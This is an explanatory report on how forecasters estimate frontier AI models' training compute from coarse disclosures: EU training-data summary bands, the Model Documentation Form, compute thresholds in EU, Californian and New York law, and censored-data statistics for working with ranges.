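# Forecasting frontier AI capabilities from coarse and partial developer disclosures

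## What forecasters want to know and what developers tell them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, seldom publish how large the models are or how much data and computation went into training them. Outside forecasters estimate these quantities from the partial figures that the companies do release, and use the estimates to judge how fast AI is advancing and what the next models may be able to do.

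A filing from September 2026 is a fair example of the information forecasters have to work with. EU law requires developers to summarise their training data on a standard form, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has three boxes for the amount of text. For one of its flagship models, OpenAI ticked the highest, "More than 10 trillion tokens", in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A token is the unit of text a language model reads, roughly three quarters of an English word, so the box covers anything above about 7.5 trillion words.

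Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, ticked the same box for SmolLM3-3B. That model has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can run on a good laptop. Hugging Face also wrote in the actual figure, 11 trillion tokens. OpenAI's filing gives no exact token count, parameter count or figure for computation.

### From parameters and data to capabilities

Forecasters want to know what the finished model can do, which is several steps removed from that box. Parameters and data determine training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute and the developer's methods determine pretraining loss. Loss and a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, determine the finished model's capabilities.

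Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers also quote it on a different scale, as "perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from pretraining, and that the many other techniques mostly harness it. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), agrees at least that loss is useful for prediction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Methods matter here because two developers with the same compute can reach different losses, for example if one has cleaner data or a better design. When the field as a whole gets the same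 capability for less compute, forecasters call it algorithmic progress.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. Developers reward the model for good answers or completed tasks, and in Kaplan's account this is when it learns to solve science problems and write code. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains, which are large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses on the curve OpenAI published. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining.

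In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov made a rough estimate of how fast capability rises when loss is held constant, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). At fixed loss, scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. If it does, a forecaster who knew a model's loss exactly, but nothing about its later training, would still miss around half of the trend.

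Each link in the chain is imprecise. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) add a further link from capabilities to risk, and describe the whole as a series of imperfect correlations that leaves compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They also warn that particular capabilities can jump, or appear to jump, even as loss improves smoothly.

### The arithmetic of training compute

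Training compute is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), while FLOP/s is a measure of speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so running it at full speed for a week takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The first link in the chain has a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large public database of training compute, explains the factor of six in *Estimation*. To make a prediction, the model multiplies an incoming value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing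 the total to about six. If the developer runs through the data more than once, D counts the tokens in every pass, so the dataset's size can understate D.

SmolLM3 makes a convenient example because its developer published both inputs. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the 3-billion-parameter model went through 11.2 trillion tokens in pretraining:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.12 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

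A single A100 at full speed would take about twenty years to do this. Hugging Face used 384 of the faster H100 chips for 24 days.

If Hugging Face had disclosed SmolLM3's token count only by ticking the box, the parameter count and the 10-trillion-token floor would still give a minimum of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which happens to be close to the true figure. For GPT-6 Astra, the same box gives no minimum because the parameter count is missing. The box would also cover a model with a hundred times SmolLM3's parameters and three times its tokens, which would have taken 300 times the compute, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

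The word "active" matters because of mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary, "dense" model such as SmolLM3, every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts perform no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the compute.

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the active count, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total by mistake would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high. The error would also put the estimate above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers who advertise a parameter count often give the total because it is larger.

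There is some disagreement about what belongs in C, so two honest developers could report different figures for the same model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that developers leave out discarded versions of a model and operations repeated only to save memory. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. In the cases they looked at, fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and never more than about 14% except in a small robotics model. But they were writing in 2024, before reasoning models made reinforcement learning much more important. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

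### Why forecasters use a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, steps of equal size multiply a quantity by the same factor. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

One reason for using such a scale is that model sizes vary so widely. Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so on a linear chart every model but the newest would appear near the bottom. The scale also turns the formula's multiplication into addition. In powers of ten, SmolLM3's compute is 0.8 (for the six) plus 9.5 (parameters) plus 13.0 (tokens), or 23.3. An error of half an order of magnitude in the parameter count therefore changes the compute estimate by the same amount, whatever the model's size.

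Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 and 31, respectively, in either direction. Heim and Koessler put the historical growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 3 equals about nine months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals about two and a half years.

### The kinds of fragment

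Developers release information in several forms. An exact figure, like Hugging Face's, is the best form and the rarest for frontier models. Even an exact token count needs a little care, because the same text yields different counts under different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Hugging Face names the tokenizer it used.

For one of its 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano models, NVIDIA ticked the middle box, "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens". That range spans four orders of magnitude. Its midpoint is 100 billion tokens on a logarithmic scale but about 5 trillion on a linear one, so a forecaster's "middle" guess depends on the scale.

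A floor is a lower limit alone, such as OpenAI's "more than 10 trillion", and a ceiling is an upper limit alone. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, gave a ceiling in December 2026, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less.

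Forecasters began revising their estimates within hours. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models. After learning of the ceiling, Nesov halved the estimate of the hardware behind them and cut the guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. Anthropic had mentioned neither quantity. Nesov also noticed the word "most" in the disclosure, which leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded the ceiling.

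Relative statements compare one model with another without giving the size of either. In a message that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic gave both a ceiling and a relative statement, saying that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger". The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are also relative statements in practice. Their numbers are precise, but Mowshowitz notes that differences in data and tokenizers make them hard to compare between companies. Comparing models within one company's family is far safer.

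Some disclosures are missing entirely. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI accountability group AIAL reports finding 80 of the EU summaries and, on a preliminary count, 46 models that lacked one. The gap is wider for compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a companion to an article on the statistics site Our World in Data, reports that half of the models on the site's chart of training compute have no estimate, even from outsiders. Most of the missing ones are frontier models. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that a model without a figure is small, or that the models with known figures are typical of the rest.

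Floors, ceilings and bands all produce what statisticians call censored values. A value is censored when an observer knows only that it lies above a limit, below one or between two. If a bathroom scale stops at 150 kilograms, for example, a reading of 150 means that the person weighs at least that much. Entering GPT-6 Astra's text data as 10 trillion tokens would be the same kind of mistake as recording that person's weight as 150 kilograms.

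### Who uses the estimates, and why an input matters

Regulators make the most formal use of training compute. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test.

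Forecasters use the same figures to project how many models will cross a given compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The underlying database covers more than 3,200 systems, and Epoch AI says the Stanford AI Index and the UK government cite its research. Much of what the public reads about the growth of AI, on sites such as Our World in Data, also relies on these estimates.

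Ritchie asks about compute because tests of a finished model do not show how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better know-how. Growth in compute has to wait for chip factories, data centres and power lines, whereas better methods face far fewer physical limits, so the two imply very different futures. She concedes that compute looks like an odd thing to ask for, since a model's capabilities seem to matter more than what went into it and outsiders can test them directly.

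Forecasters need to know how much compute a developer used to work out how much its methods improved. Suppose a new model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 100 times last year's compute. Better methods account for a factor of two if the developer used 50 times last year's compute, but a factor of 20 if it used five times. Forecasters cannot distinguish these cases using an outside estimate of compute that could be wrong by a factor of 30.

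The real case in late 2026 is similar. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's published losses had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Larger training runs or better methods could produce this acceleration. Mowshowitz mentions, but doubts, a third possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Ritchie found no direct compute figure from the developer of any leading model on her timeline, so the loss curve alone does not show which explanation is right.

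The upper bound Anthropic disclosed on its models' compute is some evidence that better methods helped advance the frontier. According to McCandlish, at least some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less compute than Epoch AI estimates xAI had used for Grok-3 well over a year earlier.

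## Collecting the disclosures and writing each one as a range

To use a disclosure in a calculation, a forecaster first writes it as a range from the lowest to the highest value it allows for one quantity in one model. OpenAI's tick for GPT-6 Astra becomes "text data: above 10^13 tokens, no upper limit". It helps to note beside each range what the developer counted, because two developers can tick the same box after counting different things. It also helps to note who received the figure, because the most detailed figures go to people who are not allowed to pass them on.

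### The EU public summary

The broadest public source is the training-content summary, which developers must publish for general-purpose models they place on the EU market. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* says developers must post it on their own website and on every public channel that distributes the model, by the time the model reaches that market. The developer ticks one of three boxes for each type of data.

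| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

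The middle band spans four orders of magnitude for text, three for images and two for audio and video, and the top band has no upper limit.

The boxes cover fine-tuning and post-training as well as pretraining, according to *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, a critique by Open Future, which had proposed a more exact form. Anthropic, for example, lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning as part of its text corpus. These later stages probably add little to a frontier model's token total, at least compared with a band four orders of magnitude wide.

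Repetition can matter far more, because the developer reports the size of the data, not the number of tokens processed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an anonymous example in which a developer ran a 2.6-billion-parameter language model through 61 billion tokens 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens in all. The dataset's size is near the bottom of the middle band, but the number of tokens processed is about equal to the lower limit of the top band.

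A similar problem arises because developers may leave "dynamic datasets" (ones that keep changing) out of the estimate. The omitted data can only raise the total, so the lower bound still holds for a developer that ticked the top box, but the true total for one that ticked the middle box could exceed 10 trillion tokens.

A company that modifies an existing model reports only the data it used for the modification, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. If it took a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on 2 billion more, it would tick the middle box. A forecaster should therefore check whether a model builds on another before using the reported size of its training data.

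### Three flagship filings

The form has a field for this, called "model dependencies", and another for the latest date of data collection. Three filings from summer 2026 show what developers put in them: OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 |
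|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Other data | Top band for images, audio and video | Top band for images; no audio or video | Top band for images, audio and video |
| Model dependencies | "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" | "Not applicable" | "Not applicable" |
| Latest data | Some up to 6 August 2026 | Some up to July 2026 | June 2026, with later refinement |
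| Period of web crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| On the EU market | 3 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |

The text boxes give the same range for all three models. The dependencies field is more useful, because a forecaster can learn about a company's current methods and hardware from a newly pretrained model, but may not be able to from an older model that was trained further.

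OpenAI's answer is the clearest. Anthropic and xAI answered "Not applicable", but they could still have started from an unreleased model if they interpreted the field as developers do on a related EU form, the Model Documentation Form. On that form, developers list only parent models that were already on the market, and otherwise write "N/A".

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with a large pretraining run, and everything its developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. A new summary with no dependencies is therefore reasonable evidence of a new pretraining run, but not proof, because a cautious developer might file one for every product it releases. For example, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin lists separate summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but two filings don't establish that Anthropic pretrained twice.

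One filing can also cover several models. OpenAI wrote that its data disclosures for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a later version could appear with no new summary. AIAL lists a single summary for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and another for NVIDIA's whole Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. A forecaster shouldn't assume that the band ticked for a family holds for its smallest model.

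The collection dates show roughly when training was still going on, but not when it began. OpenAI collected its latest data four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. That leaves very little time to pretrain and test a frontier model, so this data probably went into a later stage of training. OpenAI's web crawl had stopped around May, which may be closer to the end of pretraining, although developers can also add fresh web text late. xAI's date is the least precise because the company is still refining Grok 4.5 on new data, so a benchmark run months after the filing may test a somewhat different model.

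OpenAI also wrote that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic training data, so some of GPT-6 Astra's training must have happened after a working version of GPT-5.6 existed.

The audio and video boxes add less to an estimate of training scale than their size suggests, because OpenAI used some of this material as transcripts and captions. At an ordinary speaking rate, an hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. A million hours of transcripts would be about 12 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the floor for text. Training directly on sound or video frames could take far more computation, but the filing contains no breakdown.

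### How little the top band separates

Most frontier filings fall in the same band. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 entries from nine providers in July 2026. Six were in the top text band, five in the middle and none in the lowest.

The top group contained Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, alongside two open models, the Swiss Apertus-70B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. The middle group contained three Microsoft Phi models, the Polish model Bielik and a model from Bria, an image-generation company. The sample is small and three of its entries are closely related, but all the frontier models in it were in the top group, so a forecaster who already knew that a model was a frontier model learned nothing from its text box.

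Even very small models can reach the top band. Another of the Commission's anonymous examples is a language model with 600 million parameters that processed 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute was only about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Maynard made the same point earlier that month in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, noting that readers cannot tell from the form whether a model was trained on 12 trillion tokens or 50 trillion. For a model of the same size, training on 50 trillion would take about four times the compute. At the trend rate of fourfold growth a year, that difference equals a year of progress.

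The filings also took time to appear. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found early in the year that no major provider had published one, more than six months after the template came out. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among those without a summary. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still had not filed when Maynard wrote the earlier July post, but all three have filed since.

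AIAL's preliminary list of missing summaries includes well-known models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some other models lawfully have no summary yet, because developers have until August 2027 to provide one for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. Some summaries may exist but be hard to find, since there is no central register. Maynard had to extract SmolLM3's summary from the source code of a web app.

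Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation also grade the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes their method, which scores transparency (whether the information is clear, complete and detailed enough) and usefulness (whether people can use it to exercise their rights). The researchers applied it to the five summaries they could find by 12 January 2026, and AIAL has since graded dozens more. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Grok 4.5 received C for both.

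*Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's evaluation of that model's filing, gave scores of 56% and 49%, or C and D+. The evaluators objected that Anthropic named no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and did not list the models that produced its synthetic data.

These grades give only limited help in estimating scale, because the grading method mainly covers copyright and data protection. SmolLM3 received B+ on both measures and GPT-6 Astra did worse, yet their developers ticked the same size range for text. A good grade also doesn't mean the developers' answers were audited, since they are all self-reported, as Maynard points out.

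### The Model Documentation Form

EU officials can obtain much finer figures through the *Model Documentation Form*. The form is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they meet the AI Act. Signatories give different information to customers, meaning companies that build the model into their own products, than to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

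| Quantity | Customers | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | One of eight bands | The same bands | Two significant figures |
| Data size | Not provided | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Training compute | Not provided | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Training time | Not provided | One of four bands | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure |
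| Energy used in training | Not provided | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |
| Compute for a sample task | Not provided | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

Customers receive their column without having to ask. Authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the code. Recipients must keep the information confidential. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it, but an ordinary forecaster will usually see none of these figures. Not every developer uses the form. In its summary, xAI answered "No" to the question of whether it had signed the code.

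The eight parameter bands are:

- 1 to 500 million
- 500 million to 5 billion
- 5 to 15 billion
- 15 to 50 billion
- 50 to 100 billion
- 100 to 500 billion
- 500 billion to 1 trillion
- over 1 trillion

Each closed band from 5 billion parameters upwards spans a factor of two to five, much narrower than the public text bands. But the bands refer to total parameters, which equal active parameters only in a dense model. If a dense model falls in the 100-to-500-billion band and its public summary shows more than 10 trillion tokens, its compute is at least 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

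For a mixture-of-experts model, multiplying the same two facts gives no upper bound on the compute and no useful lower bound. The parameter band only limits how large the active parameter count can be, since it cannot exceed the total, and the text band only sets a minimum number of tokens.

#### What "order of magnitude" means

Developers report training compute to national authorities "up to its order of magnitude", and the form's example is 10^24. The instructions do not specify whether to truncate or round. If the developer truncates, 10^24 means anything from 10^24 up to 10^25 FLOP. If it rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, the same entry means roughly 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

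A model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would appear as 10^24 if the developer truncated the figure and 10^25 if the developer rounded it. An official who saw an entry of 10^24 and didn't know which method the developer had used would have to allow for anything from 3.2 × 10^23 to 10^25, a range of one and a half orders of magnitude. The difference matters most for an entry of 10^25. A model with that entry would be at or above the EU's systemic-risk threshold if the figure was truncated, but could have used less than a third of that amount if it was rounded.

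National authorities may be able to narrow the range using the rest of the form. Suppose a developer reports that generating 100,000 tokens takes 1.0 × 10^16 operations, or 10^11 per token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model has about 50 billion active parameters. If the developer also reports 2 × 10^13 training tokens, rounding to one significant figure puts the true count between 15 and 25 trillion. For a single pass through the data, the compute formula gives between 4.5 × 10^24 and 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This range spans less than a factor of two, although the form is supposed to provide only an order of magnitude. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, and long inputs or repeated data would make it less accurate, but it would be a good check.

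The training-time bands are under one month, one to three months, three to six months, and over six months. The developer also has to describe the period it measured, because "three to six months" might cover pretraining alone or include all the later stages.

### Legal thresholds as yes-or-no answers

If a developer confirms that a model's compute is above 10^25 FLOP, the forecaster has a lower bound, and if the developer denies it, the forecaster has an upper bound. Answers about two thresholds can give both bounds. For example, the compute of a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26 would be known to within one order of magnitude, provided that both laws counted the same operations.

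For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 would count the compute for all 100.

Developers may leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, training separate reward models, and operations repeated to save memory. If they distilled the model, meaning they trained it on a larger model's outputs, they may also leave out the compute behind the larger model. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it.

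California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, likewise notes that the law counts retraining toward the total. The definition does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The EU total would include both and come to 1.1 × 10^26, while on a plain reading of the Californian definition the total would be 8 × 10^25, below the threshold.

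New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also had a test based on training cost and covered some distilled models, but the governor then negotiated amendments to bring the law closer to California's. California's definition is a sensible starting point, though a forecaster should check the amended New York text for a model near the threshold.

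Neither EU nor Californian law requires developers to publish a compute figure for each model. SB 53 also applies to a company that has only begun to train a frontier model, so being a "frontier developer" doesn't mean that any particular product is above 10^26 operations. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models were below that figure, which forecasters could not have inferred from its legal status.

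In the EU, developers must report training compute to the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. They report it to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the reported value, so that entry means about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. Some reported figures describe planned training runs, because the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before pretraining begins.

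The public may eventually get the yes-or-no answer, because *Article 52* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published the list as of early December 2026.

Even when the list appears, a forecaster should be careful about turning it into compute ranges. The Commission can add a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities or impact, and a developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that it shouldn't count. Being on the list will be strong evidence of large-scale training, but it won't prove that a model used at least 10^25 FLOP. Absence from the list will be even weaker evidence that a model used less.

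The AI Office's formal requests for information could provide a similar clue. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. A list of the companies that received the extra questions would separate those providers from the other recipients, but 虎嗅网 notes that the Commission has not published even the full list of recipients.

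The European Commission also has a lower threshold, treating 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, developers of ordinary models count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which is narrower than the cumulative total used at 10^25. A public summary doesn't prove that a model used at least 10^23 FLOP, because the threshold is only indicative and a company can file voluntarily.

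### California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish documentation about the data used to train it. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022, including some older models that have no EU summary yet.

The documentation must include the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges", with estimates for dynamic datasets. The legislature didn't define those ranges, so a forecaster has to take the range from the developer's own words. If a company wrote "between 10 and 20 trillion tokens", the disclosure would be far more informative than the EU's top box. "Trillions of data points" would most naturally mean at least about 10^12, with an uncertain upper limit.

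It is even unclear what counts as a data point, which could be a token, a document, an image or a conversation. A billion web pages might contain around a trillion tokens, so mistaking pages for tokens would make the estimate about a thousand times too low. The law's definition of training also includes testing and validation, so the total may contain data that never changed the model's parameters.

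Developers must also state when they collected the data and when they first used each dataset in development. First-use dates could be more useful than the EU's latest-data field because they give evidence of when training began. Their usefulness depends on how specific the developer is. A date for one web crawl used in pretraining would help a great deal, but a single date for "our datasets" could refer to experiments years before the model existed.

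### One-sided and relative statements

Some of the best ranges come from remarks that no form required. Maynard found that Bria ticked the middle box for text, which covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, but added "up to 19.2 billion tokens". The note lowers the ceiling to 19.2 billion, which narrows the range from a factor of 10,000 to about 19. A forecaster should keep both the box and the note, because the floor still comes from the box.

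Anthropic's remark that the models after Claude Sonnet 3.7 would be "much bigger" needs more care, because it compares two unknown quantities. If Sonnet 3.7 took 10^25 FLOP to train, a model trained with five times as much compute would be "much bigger" and still below 10^26. The remark is best recorded as a ratio greater than one between the later model's compute and Sonnet 3.7's, to be used once there is a figure for either model.

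A number in a technical report can also leave out information. Maynard found no EU summary for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but its technical report describes training on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. This figure is more informative than a tick in the top box, but the number of text tokens can't be calculated from it because the visual share is unknown. It also excludes the tokens used to train Kimi K2, the earlier model that Moonshot continued training to make K2.5.

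The table below gives the range for each kind of fragment, with an example where the range depends on the entry.

| Fragment | Range | Who sees it | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary, top text box | Above 10^13 tokens | Public | Covers 3-billion-parameter models as well as flagships |
| EU summary, middle text box | 10^9 to 10^13 tokens | Public | Repeated passes and omitted dynamic data can break the ceiling |
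| EU summary, latest data date | Training still under way around that date | Public | Often reflects the last stages, not pretraining |
| Documentation Form, parameters: "500B—1T" | 5 × 10^11 to 10^12 | Customers; national authorities on request | Total parameters, not active ones |
| Documentation Form, compute: "10^24" | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP if truncated; 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24 if rounded | National authorities, on request | The form doesn't specify which |
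| Documentation Form, training time: "3—6 months" | Three to six months | National authorities, on request | Developers choose the period they measure |
| EU notification: "2.3 × 10^25" | 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | May be an estimate made before training |
| EU systemic-risk status | Probably above 10^25 FLOP | Commission; the public once a list appears | The Commission can also designate smaller models |
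| California or New York threshold | Above or below 10^26 operations | Public only if the developer states it | A company's status doesn't identify the model |
| AB 2013 data size | The developer's own range | Public | "Data points" may not be tokens |
| "Up to 19.2 billion tokens" | At most 1.92 × 10^10 tokens | Public | The floor has to come from elsewhere |
| "Much bigger" than an earlier model | A ratio above one | Public | Fixes neither model's size |

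## Estimating from ranges with censored-data statistics

Once the disclosures are written as ranges, a forecaster can use them to estimate the training compute of a typical frontier model or how fast compute is growing. Ordinary averages and trend lines need a number for each model, but most entries are only limits. Epoch AI has found descriptions as loose as "months" of training time or "trillions" of data points.

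Other fields had to work with ranges instead of exact values long before AI. A scan can show that a tumour has come back since the last scan, but not on which day, and many surveys ask people to tick an income band. Statisticians have methods for such data that use each range without replacing it with a single number.

### The likelihood of a mixed set of disclosures

The usual approach starts with a guess about how compute varies across models, for example that its logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a certain mean and spread. The forecaster then calculates the likelihood, which is how probable the actual disclosures would be if the guess were right. Software repeats the calculation for many guesses and keeps the one with the highest likelihood.

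Each kind of disclosure contributes a different term to the likelihood. If F(x) is the probability that a model's value is at or below x, then a band from a to b contributes F(b) − F(a), the probability that the value falls inside it. A ceiling of b contributes F(b), and a floor of a contributes 1 − F(a). An exact value contributes the height of the density curve at that value. If the models are independent, the likelihood is the product of these terms.

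The table uses four made-up models, one with each kind of disclosure, to compare two guesses about the distribution they come from. In both, log10 C has a standard deviation of 0.5, but its mean is 25.0 in one and 25.5 in the other.

| Disclosure | Contribution | Mean 25.0 | Mean 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Density at 25.2 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | F(26) − F(25) | 0.48 | 0.68 |
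| Below 10^26 | F(26) | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Above 10^25 | 1 − F(25) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Product | | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The disclosures are almost twice as likely with a mean of 25.5 as with a mean of 25.0. The only exact figure is closer to 25.0, but the floor and the band outweigh it. A limit that nearly every model would satisfy has little effect, because it multiplies the likelihood by a number close to 1 whatever the guessed mean. The top text box on the EU form is such a limit for frontier models.

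The manual for *intreg*, a command in the statistics package Stata, gives the same formula in logarithms, so the terms are added instead of multiplied. Models from one company aren't really independent, since they share staff, data and chips, but *intreg* has an option that adjusts the margins of error for such clusters.

### Midpoints and missing models

Replacing each band with its midpoint and then using ordinary methods can overstate compute. Suppose log10 C has a mean of 25.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would cluster near the bottom of that band, because larger models are rarer, and their average log10 C would be about 26.3, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The band's logarithmic midpoint, 3.2 × 10^26, is 1.6 times that value, and its ordinary midpoint, 5.5 × 10^26, is 2.8 times that value.

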